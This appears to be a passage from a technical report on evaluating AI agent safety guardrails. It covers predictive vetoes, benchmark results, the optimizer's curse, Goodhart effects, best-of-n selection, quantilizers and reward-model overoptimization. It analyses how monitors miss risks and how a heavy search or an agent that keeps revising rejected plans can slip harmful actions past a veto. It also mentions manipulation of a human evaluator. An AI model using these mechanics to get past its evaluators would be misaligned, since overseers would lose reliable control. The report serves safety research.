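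DreamGuard's predictions seem to help mainly by reducing false alarms. When Lin and colleagues calculated the scores from the current summary instead of the predicted one, the share of unsafe runs the guardrail caught on ASSE-Security fell only from 77.2 to 76.1 percent, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent.

### Three ways of using predictions

A guardrail can make an agent safer for reasons unrelated to the quality of the guardrail's predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately examines how agents use predictions, how accurate the predictions are, and whether their content matters.

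The tests used two environments. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced HarnessAudit, a set of 210 office-type tasks in fields such as finance, health care and software. An agent can break the rules by using a forbidden tool, opening records outside its task or passing on private information. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced 161 household scenarios in a physics simulator, with hazards such as a stove left on after cooking.

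Zhao and colleagues tested four agents, each of which also served as its own predictor, using SafePred's direct form of prediction. They compared three settings:

- **No predictions.** The agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Optional predictions.** The agent can consult the predictor about an action and then decide for itself.
- **Blocking predictions.** The guardrail checks proposed actions and returns risky ones to the agent for revision, then checks the revised action too.

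In the table, safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with each violation. Completion includes partial credit for partly finished tasks. Safe success is the share of household runs that reached the goal and passed every safety check.

| Agent | Predictions | Office: safety adherence | Office: completion | Household: task success | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
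| | Optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | Blocking | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | Optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
| | Blocking | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | Optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| | Blocking | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
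| | Optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | Blocking | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

Blocking raised all four agents' safety adherence in the office tasks by 3 to 10 points. Optional predictions had no consistent effect, perhaps partly because agents often didn't consult the predictor. They did so at least once in 25 to 47 percent of office tasks and in no more than 16 percent of household tasks.

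In the household tasks, blocking probably helped Gemini-3.7-Flash, whose safe success rose, and may have harmed GLM-5.3-Flash, whose safe success fell by 7 points. The other two agents also declined, but by too little to mean much. Qwen3.5-27B's decline amounts to one scenario out of 161. GPT-5.6-Terra's was 1.5 points, and it becomes a rise of 2.2 points if runs whose safety nobody could determine are left out. Larger differences can arise without any predictions, since GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success in household tasks was 5.5 points lower when the optional predictor was available, even though the agent never consulted it.

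The guardrail also lowered task completion for most agents. In the office tasks, blocking reduced completion by 8.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3-Flash, 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra and 1.2 for Qwen3.5-27B, and left it unchanged for Gemini-3.7-Flash. In the household tasks, completion fell by about 4 percentage points for three of the four agents. Token use per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the office and from 45,000 to 141,000 in the household.

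Using a different model as the predictor didn't remove the trade-off between safety and completion. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, blocking raised safety adherence by 8.3 points when the agent's own model made the predictions, 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, and 2.7 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash did. Completion fell slightly in each case.

### High accuracy with many missed risks

Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions themselves on recorded runs, using seven models. Each predictor was given the record of a run up to a proposed action and had to predict whether a particular step would be risky and which rule it would break. The proposed action was step one, and the test extended to step six in office runs and step three in household runs.

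Many predictors were right about most steps but missed many of the risky ones, which is easy to do when most steps are harmless. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are risky, and a predictor flags 10 of those 50 along with 10 harmless steps. It is right about 10 risky steps and 940 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 95 percent, the same as that of a predictor that never flags anything. But its *recall*, the share of risky steps that it flags, is only 20 percent. The most accurate models in these tests did not always catch the most risks.

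Recall also tended to fall as the predictors looked further ahead. Several models detected far fewer risky steps after step one, although their accuracy stayed about the same. In the office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's recall at steps two to six was always lower than at step one. This was true whether the model had the task's full rules or only rules extracted from other tasks, and whether it predicted the later step directly or worked through the steps in between. However, the world model Qwen-AgentWorld had fairly stable recall when it predicted directly, and some models' recall recovered at later steps in the household tasks.

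Neither predicting directly nor working through the intermediate steps was better overall, so SafePred's choice to predict directly is reasonable but not clearly right. At step six, with the full rules, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate when it worked through the intermediate steps, but it caught fewer risks.

The test may exaggerate how much poor long-range recall would weaken a veto. If a predictor foresees a leak at step four and it happens at step five, the test counts both a false alarm and a miss, although the warning was essentially correct. A guardrail that checks every action could also still stop the leak at step five. Long-range misses matter most when an early action makes later harm unavoidable, as with the change to the computer's version of Python.

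Chen and colleagues had guardrails label individual steps in WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time, and two guardrails without prediction were right 89.4 and 89.5 percent. Readers can't tell from these similar figures which guardrail caught the most unsafe steps, so developers should report miss rates as well as accuracy.

### What happens when the predictions are wrong

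Zhao and colleagues tested whether the guardrail depended on good predictions in the office tasks by altering the predictions before they reached the guardrail and the agent. The most drastic change replaced every warning with an approval and vice versa. In another test, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and used the actual result instead of a prediction.

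| Predictions | Qwen3.5-27B: safety / completion | GLM-5.3-Flash: safety / completion | Gemini-3.7-Flash: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Genuine | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Replaced by sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Every agent got its highest safety score when the guardrail's predictions were inverted. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted guardrail blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break rules. Gemini-3.7-Flash got a perfect safety score while completing less than 5 percent of its work. A high safety score therefore can't show that a guardrail predicts well, and even a modest improvement may come partly from the agent doing less.

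Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text. Safety adherence for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist when the content of predictions is useless, but the replacement did not alter the predictor's judgment of whether an action was risky, so the guardrail could still block the right actions. The result mainly suggests that explanations help agents find an acceptable way to finish a task. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, removing or garbling the explanations lowered both scores.

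The sandbox results suggest that better short-term predictions would help some agents much more than others. Knowing the actual result of each action raised safety adherence by 10 points for Gemini-3.7-Flash but made almost no difference for the other two agents. A sandbox reveals only the immediate effects that the available checks can detect.

In one household run, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring the water again. This time, the predictor noted the same hazard but scored it too low, at 0.45, and the guardrail let the agent pour because the score was below the threshold of 0.7.

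### Turning a forecast into a better decision

Training can teach a guardrail to make better use of its forecasts. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to forecast how a run will continue and to judge whether the run is safe. During training, the model received a higher reward for forecasts that helped it reach the right judgment. On LPS-Bench, which tests long tasks on a computer, attacks succeeded 84.2 percent of the time without a guardrail, 21.1 percent with a version of the guardrail that didn't forecast, and 7.5 percent with the full version.

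When the researchers gave the model the true continuation instead of its own forecast, attacks still succeeded 5.3 percent of the time, so perfect forecasts would have removed less than a third of the remaining failures. Forecasting also made the guardrail less disruptive. On AgentDojo, agents completed 68.0 percent of harmless tasks when the guardrail used forecasts and 52.6 percent when it didn't.

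Even an accurate warning can do harm if the agent responds badly to it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a model to predict when an agent would fail at its task. Given a failing run and a successful one, the model rated the failing run as more likely to fail about 94 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.94). Yet when the researchers responded to its warnings by undoing the agent's last action and having the agent try again, one agent's success rate on a set of questions fell from 64 to 38 percent.

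They explain this with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that intervening fixes, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot test on household tasks in ALFWorld, the agent failed at 89% of tasks without intervention. Intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed but caused 56% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail, so it should raise the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed at only half the tasks, intervening with the same two rates would have lowered its success rate by 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions of failure would raise success by only 4 to 8 points.

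*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) adds that a failure predictor for coding agents can get a high AUROC just by recognizing difficult tasks. It recommends comparing runs on the same task and judging an alarm by whether the response to it fixes the problem.

A veto meant to prevent catastrophes is less vulnerable to this problem, because it succeeds if it stops the catastrophic action, even when the agent then fails its task. But people will be tempted to turn it off if it makes agents much less useful.

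### Consequences for the three demands

The missed risks are a serious problem for full scoring, because a plan's estimated value leaves out any harm that the predictor fails to predict. The predictors were often worst at predicting harms several steps away. Neither SafePred nor DreamGuard was built for full scoring, since neither estimates an action's benefits or a calibrated probability for each outcome.

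These experiments provide little evidence about ranking. SafePred can check several candidate actions, but Chen and colleagues had the agent propose only one at a time, and Zhao and colleagues tested only whether to allow an action. Missed risks would distort a ranking mainly if the predictor missed them in some candidates but not others. The earlier tests in which agents compared an original tool call with a revision are better evidence that current predictors can support a ranking.

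The results are most informative about vetoes. Blocking actions reduced ordinary rule violations in office tasks, but only giving the agent predictions did not reliably reduce them. Developers could find out how much of such a reduction comes from good predictions by comparing the guardrail with one that blocks the same number of actions at random.

These tests don't establish how well a veto would prevent catastrophes, because the harms in them were neither rare nor catastrophic. When Liu and colleagues ran teams of agents on the HarnessAudit tasks, more than half of the agents broke a rule in an average task. Lu and colleagues deliberately left exceedingly rare risks out of the household scenarios. Even if an agent completed all 210 office tasks without a violation, its risk per task could be as high as 1.4 percent, almost 300 times the drought example's threshold of 1 in 20,000. The guardrails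 also don't use anything like the Bayesian harm bound, so the tests provide no evidence about that method.

Some catastrophes may be easier to detect than these violations because they require a conspicuous step, such as deleting every backup. But in these tests, someone had already written rules against the harms the predictors had to foresee, an advantage they would lack for a disaster with an unknown cause.

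## How selection among many candidates raises the required accuracy

In the guardrail tests, the evaluator checked one proposal at a time. Many systems instead generate a large number of candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. *Optimization pressure* on the evaluator is how strongly a process selects actions for the evaluator's approval. Its simplest measure is the number of candidates, *n*. An evaluator that is accurate on typical candidates can be badly wrong about the winner, because a candidate can win by being overrated as well as by being good.

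### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate the problem with three options that are all truly worth 0. The estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A person who always picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

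Unequal values and other kinds of error don't remove the effect. Let â again be the option with the highest estimate and a* the option that is truly best. Then, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*,

V̂(â) − V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − V(a*) ≥ V̂(a*) − V(a*)

The first step holds because a* is worth at least as much as â, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than â. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages zero or more.

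The curse is worst when the options are equally good, and it weakens as their values spread apart. For three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when Δ is 1 and 0.21 when Δ is 2. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.05 because of a simulation error. Errors that all the options share also weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the winner is overrated 75 percent of the time, because only one of the two estimates has to be too high. If the errors are always the same, the winner is overrated half the time and the average overestimate is zero.

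If *n* candidates are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation *s*, the winner's overestimate is the largest of the *n* errors. Its average is m(n) × *s*, where m(n) depends only on *n*. To keep this average at or below B points, *s* must be at most B/m(n).

| Candidates | Average of the largest error | Largest *s* that keeps the average overestimate at 1 point |
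|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 *s* | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.5 *s* | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 *s* | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 *s* | 0.26 |
| 1 million | 4.9 *s* | 0.21 |

The largest error grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. It is a little below √(2 ln n) × s, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. To keep the largest error the same when going from 10 candidates to a million, s must be about 3.2 times smaller. If a predictor's errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, ten times as much data would support this 100,000-fold increase in candidates.

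If all the candidates are equally good, the water utility loses nothing by picking the most overrated one. But the overestimate can lead to a worse choice when the utility compares that candidate with an option outside the search, such as doing nothing. Suppose every new drought plan is truly worth −5 points, the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 4, and it correctly values doing nothing at 0. With three plans, the highest estimate averages −1.6, so the utility will usually do nothing. With 100 plans, the highest estimate averages +5, so the utility will almost always adopt a harmful plan.

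An error margin calibrated on typical cases can be too small when an evaluator selects among many candidates. If 5 percent of individual overestimates exceed the margin, the largest of 100 independent overestimates will exceed it more than 99 percent of the time. Developers should therefore calibrate margins on the candidates selected in past searches of the same size.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates skeptically. If true values are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected true value of a candidate is

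μ + [σ² / (σ² + s²)] × (estimate − μ)

With μ = 0 and σ = s = 10, a plan with an estimate of 30 has an expected value of only 15. Decisions based on these adjusted values avoid the curse. The adjustment leaves the order unchanged when all errors have the same standard deviation, but it can change the order when they don't. An estimate of 30 with s = 20 shrinks to 6, while an estimate of 15 with s = 5 shrinks only to 12, so the second plan should be preferred. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. A developer could estimate them from past results for routine proposals, but this is much harder for unfamiliar ones.

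### When more search still helps

Although search makes the winner's score less trustworthy, it can still find better actions. If true values and errors are both normal and independent of each other, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), so the winner's estimate averages m(n) × √(σ² + s²) above the mean. The adjustment above then gives its average true value:

m(n) × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

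The table uses a mean of 0 and σ = s = 10, so errors vary as much as the true values do.

| Candidates | Winner's estimated value | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 38.5 |
| 1 million | 68.8 | 34.4 | 48.6 |

Half of the top-scoring candidate's score is error, however many candidates the evaluator compares. Its true value still rises as the number of candidates grows, and is always 71 percent of what a perfect evaluator would achieve.

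The regret grows from 4.5 to 14.2 points over the same range. When *s* is small compared with σ, both the regret and the overestimate are roughly proportional to s² × m(n), so a search 100,000 times as large needs errors only about 1.8 times smaller to keep them constant.

### Heavy tails

These results depend on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value increases. In the heavy-tailed distribution used here for comparison with normal errors, doubling the size of a large error makes it about eight times as rare. Most of the errors are slight underestimates, which offset a few large overestimates so that the average error is zero.

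| Candidates | Largest normal error, on average | Largest heavy-tailed error, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 *s* | 1.7 *s* |
| 100 | 2.5 *s* | 5.5 *s* |
| 1,000 | 3.2 *s* | 14 *s* |
| 10,000 | 3.9 *s* | 32 *s* |
| 1 million | 4.9 *s* | 155 *s* |

The normal and heavy-tailed errors have the same standard deviation and lead to similar overestimates when the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good candidates. To keep the overestimate constant as the search grows to a million such candidates, the normal errors would have to become 3.2 times smaller and the heavy-tailed errors over 90 times smaller.

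Heavy-tailed errors can also remove the benefit of searching among many candidates. When true values and errors are both normal, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. When errors have much heavier tails than true values, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a random candidate. If true values are normal with the same standard deviation as the errors, the highest-scoring of a million candidates is on average 3.4 standard deviations better than a random one under normal errors, but only about 0.03 better under the heavy-tailed ones.

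Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about an optimizer that accepts only options whose scores exceed a rising threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. If the errors instead have tails thinner than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also concludes that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is decisive.

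A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post about the result, points out that "catastrophic" is misleading. The theorem shows only that extreme search gains nothing. As long as the errors are independent of the true values, choosing a high score can't make the expected outcome worse than choosing at random.

Independence is the weakest assumption. Another commenter gives the example of a human expert who judges proposals well until one of them contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The expert's error then depends on the proposal, and nothing ensures that it behaves like random noise. Even dependence that looks harmless can matter, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator is exactly right about every option worth less than −1 or more than 1, but its errors on the mediocre options between those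 values are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from overrated mediocre options, so the winner's average true value stays at about 1 or below however strict the threshold. If the evaluator were equally inaccurate about all options, more search would raise the winner's average true value without limit, so being more accurate about the best options makes the selection worse.

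Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which score chatbot answers. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors were light-tailed too. However, neither model predicted the consequences of actions. The researchers suspect that dependence between errors and true values explains why heavy optimization still does harm in experiments.

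Overlooking a harm, even a catastrophic one, can't raise a plan's score above what the plan would be worth without that harm. Plan D, for example, scored only 19 even though the predictor almost entirely overlooked the risk of poisoning. Search therefore doesn't automatically find the plans with the largest overlooked harms, but it will if dangerous plans also tend to have large ordinary benefits, as they did in the exploding bandit.

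### Why a low average error is not enough

A developer usually knows only an evaluator's average error on a test set, not how often large errors occur. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out what that average can guarantee. They assume that a system draws *n* candidates independently from one source and picks the one with the highest score. Let ε² be the average squared error on candidates from that source.

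Any particular candidate is at most *n* times as likely to win a search as to be a single random draw, because it has only *n* chances to appear. The winner's average squared error is therefore at most nε², and its average error is at most

√n × ε

With a typical error of ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000. To keep the limit constant as the number of candidates n grows, ε must fall in proportion to 1/√n. Errors must therefore be 316 times smaller when a search grows from 10 candidates to a million.

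Huang and colleagues prove that the loss in true value can grow at about this rate. Suppose an evaluator scores all but 1 in 10,000 candidates exactly right and gives the maximum score to the rest, which are worthless. The average squared error is 1/10,000, so ε is 0.01, and an ordinary test might not include any of the misjudged candidates. A search among 100 candidates will find a worthless one about 1 percent of the time, but a search among 10,000 will find one about 63 percent of the time.

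A search can also be too small to include any good candidates. The best size is somewhere in between, and Huang and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to tell what it is.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that squared error is the wrong measure for an evaluator that only ranks, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the winner. They instead measure the share of random pairs that the evaluator misorders, and they judge the winner by how often it beats a random candidate. By this standard, picking the highest score is close to the best possible method if *n*, the number of candidates, is well chosen. Overoptimization remains a problem because the loss from the evaluator's mistakes can be as large as *n* times the share of misordered pairs, apart from a logarithmic factor. An evaluator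 that misorders one pair in 1,000 could be useless for choosing among 1,000 candidates.

This standard also poorly suits an evaluator that has to prevent catastrophes, because it treats a plan worth −80 points the same as one worth −100,000 when both are worse than plan B.

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved a related result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough average error guarantees that a policy trained on a learned reward function will be nearly optimal. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which the trained policy can still be bad, because training can lead it to situations that are rare in the test data.

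Both results are about imperfect scores, but much of what they show also applies to a perfect scorer with an imperfect predictor. For single actions, it applies directly, because a wrong forecast becomes an error in the action's estimated value. For long plans, forecast errors also accumulate over the horizon, so a low average error per step guarantees even less. The results don't apply if every candidate's error is below a known limit, because the regret is then at most twice that limit, however many candidates the system searches.

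### Missed catastrophes

The same argument applies to a veto. Let *q* be the probability that a random candidate is a missed catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic action that the veto lets through. It is the share of candidates that are catastrophic times the miss rate. The winner can be a missed catastrophe only if at least one of the *n* candidates is, and for independent candidates the chance of that is

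1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ n × q

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 candidates is catastrophic and the veto misses 1 percent of those. A randomly chosen action then has a risk of about 1 in a million, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates can have a risk of up to 1 in 100.

| Candidates | Highest possible risk with a 1 percent miss rate | Miss rate that keeps the risk within 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
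| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 63 percent | 1 in 100 million |

No developer could confirm the lower miss rates by ordinary testing, because the 3/n rule would require millions of catastrophic test cases.

The risk reaches this maximum only if missed catastrophes outrank every safe candidate. When the system screens candidates before ranking them, the ranking doesn't account for catastrophes, so the risk depends on how danger relates to ordinary benefits. If the two are unrelated, a missed catastrophe is no more likely to be ranked first than any other candidate, and the risk stays at about 1 in a million no matter how many candidates the system considers.

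For a case between these extremes, suppose that ordinary benefits are normally distributed and the evaluator estimates them perfectly, but missed catastrophes have benefits that average two standard deviations higher than those of safe actions. The best of 100 candidates is then about 32 times as likely as a random one to be a missed catastrophe, and the best of 10,000 about 375 times. With the numbers above, the risk for the best of 10,000 would be about 1 in 2,700, which is far below the maximum of 1 in 100 but still hundreds of times the risk estimated by testing random candidates.

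A developer can measure this relationship by comparing the benefits of known catastrophic candidates with those of safe ones. Dangerous shortcuts often save time or money, so the relationship seems likely to be positive in many settings.

The limit of *n* × *q* holds even if the candidates resemble one another, as long as each has the same chance *q* of being a missed catastrophe. It can fail if the evaluator's responses guide the search. An agent that revises a rejected plan until it passes is no longer drawing from the original source, and its later attempts may be much more likely to be missed catastrophes. Counting the attempts would then understate the optimization pressure.

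### Choosing at random from the best candidates

One way to limit this risk is to search widely but not always take the top candidate. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one such method, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. Here *q* is a value the developer chooses, not the probability of a missed catastrophe. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent.

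Let γ(a) be the base probability of action *a*. Actions outside the top share get a probability of zero. Those inside it have a total base probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each one's base probability by *q* to make the new probabilities sum to 1. Therefore

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

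expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If a missed catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, the expected harm is the probability of a missed catastrophe. The bound is then the same as the one for the best of *n* candidates, with 1/*q* in place of *n*. Both bounds hold because selection can multiply an action's original probability by at most *n* for the best of *n* candidates and 1/*q* for a *q*-quantilizer.

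However, a quantilizer's factor doesn't grow with the number of candidates. A system can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 10,000 candidates and choosing at random from the 100 highest-scoring ones. Sriraman and Block propose essentially this procedure and prove that its performance guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows. The table assumes normally distributed scores and the same miss rate and share of catastrophic candidates as before.

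| Method | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random choice from the top 100 of 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 10,000 | 3.9 | 1 in 100 |

Most of the protection therefore comes from accepting a lower score, and the larger search adds little compared with taking the best of 100. But no other method that keeps every action within 100 times its base probability can achieve a higher expected score, because the expected score is highest when the full factor of 100 is applied to the actions with the highest scores.

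*When to use quantilization* adds that pure imitation of the base distribution guarantees a limit on hidden harm, while pure optimization guarantees none. A quantilizer's guarantee lies between the two and is only as good as the base distribution. If people's ordinary actions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that chance to 1 in 10.

A base distribution can be safe on average and still be unsafe to quantilize. Suppose ordinary actions often have large unforeseen effects, good and bad, that cancel out on average. The quantilizer could multiply the bad effects by 100 without multiplying the good ones as much. MIRI mentions this problem and says that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if a disaster requires a particular combination of three actions, and a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each one separately, the combination can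 become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans instead would keep the factor at 10 but require searching far more possibilities.

### Scoring and vetoing under the same assumptions

When the search grows from 10 candidates to a million, a scorer's errors have to become only 3.2 times smaller if they are independent and normal. A veto's miss rate may have to fall by a factor of 100,000, but that figure assumes the worst possible relationship between misses and scores. Because the assumptions differ, the two figures are not a fair comparison of how much a larger search raises the accuracy required of a scorer and of a veto.

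First, give the veto normal errors too. Imagine an agent that proposes many variants of plan D, each with a true poisoning risk of 1 in 1,000. The predictor's errors are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a factor of ten, so its estimates are typically off by a factor of about three. For there to be at most a 1 percent chance that any variant passes, the threshold has to be as follows:

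| Variants | Threshold | Allowed miss rate per variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The allowed miss rate falls a millionfold, but the threshold falls only by a factor of 44. The developer could instead keep the threshold fixed and make the predictor's errors 2.4 times smaller. If errors are normally distributed, a veto needs about as little extra accuracy as a scorer does. A normal distribution has so little probability in its tail that a moderate safety margin is enough for a miss rate of 1 in 100 million.

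If we know only the average size of the evaluator's errors on random candidates, the average error for the highest-scoring of *n* candidates can be up to *n* times as large. An average error of 0.1 points could become 1,000 points for the highest-scoring of 10,000. For example, if a missed catastrophe is an error of 100,000 points and a random candidate has a 1 in a million chance of being one, the average error is 0.1 points. In the worst case, selecting from 10,000 candidates raises that chance to 1 in 100, which is an expected loss of 1,000 points.

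| Demand | Independent normal errors | Only the average error is known |
|---|---|---|
| Full scoring | Overestimate grows no faster than √(ln n) | Error up to *n* times the average |
| Ranking | Regret grows about as slowly, and true value keeps rising | Regret can grow in proportion to *n*, up to the range of values |
| Veto | Safety margin grows slowly | Risk up to *n* times that of a random candidate |

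So a veto isn't inherently more sensitive to search than a score, but the two differ in which error distribution is realistic and in how much damage a failure can do. Errors about ordinary effects often have many small causes, which makes a roughly normal distribution plausible. A missed catastrophe is more likely to come from one large gap in the predictor's information. A predictor from 1930 that had no information about the ozone layer would have passed every variant of a chlorofluorocarbon refrigerant, even with a moderate safety margin.

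Ordinary effects are also limited in scale. If every plan that passes the veto is worth between −20 and 20 points, not counting any catastrophe, even the worst ranking loses at most 40 points from ordinary effects, while a missed catastrophe loses 100,000. When an evaluator screens plans before ranking them, a large search can therefore do more harm through veto errors than through ranking errors, even though the same formula limits both.

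A guarantee that covers every candidate avoids the problem. If each action's upper bound on risk is valid, the selected action's risk is below the threshold whether the system searched ten actions or a billion. The Bayesian bound from the most alarming plausible theory provides such a guarantee, because it holds for all actions at once with high probability. An average miss rate from a test set doesn't cover every candidate, so a developer who relies on it also has to limit the search.

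Limiting the search is difficult when the developer can't see all of it. An agent may consider thousands of plans internally before it proposes ten, and its training may already have favored plans that similar evaluators overrate. A developer who counts only the ten candidates could greatly underestimate how much optimization produced them.

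## Experiments on evaluators under heavy search

The harm from a larger search depends on the evaluator's errors, so researchers have measured what happens when systems optimize against real evaluators. Most of these experiments test reward models and AI judges, which rate an answer directly without predicting its consequences. These models and judges correspond to the scorer in factored evaluation, and far fewer experiments test predictors.

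### The 2022 curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold model.

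They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model's behavior, they used the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new system is than the original to give the answers it gives. For best-of-n it is

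ln n − (n − 1)/n

so it grows slowly, from 1.4 with 10 candidates to 5.9 with 1,000.

The proxy's score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimization later lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

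The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at about 1,400 candidates and then declines slowly.

| Candidates | *d* | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

Larger proxies withstood more optimization, because β fell steadily as they grew. In reinforcement learning with α = 1, cutting β from one half to one third moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 and almost doubles its height. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

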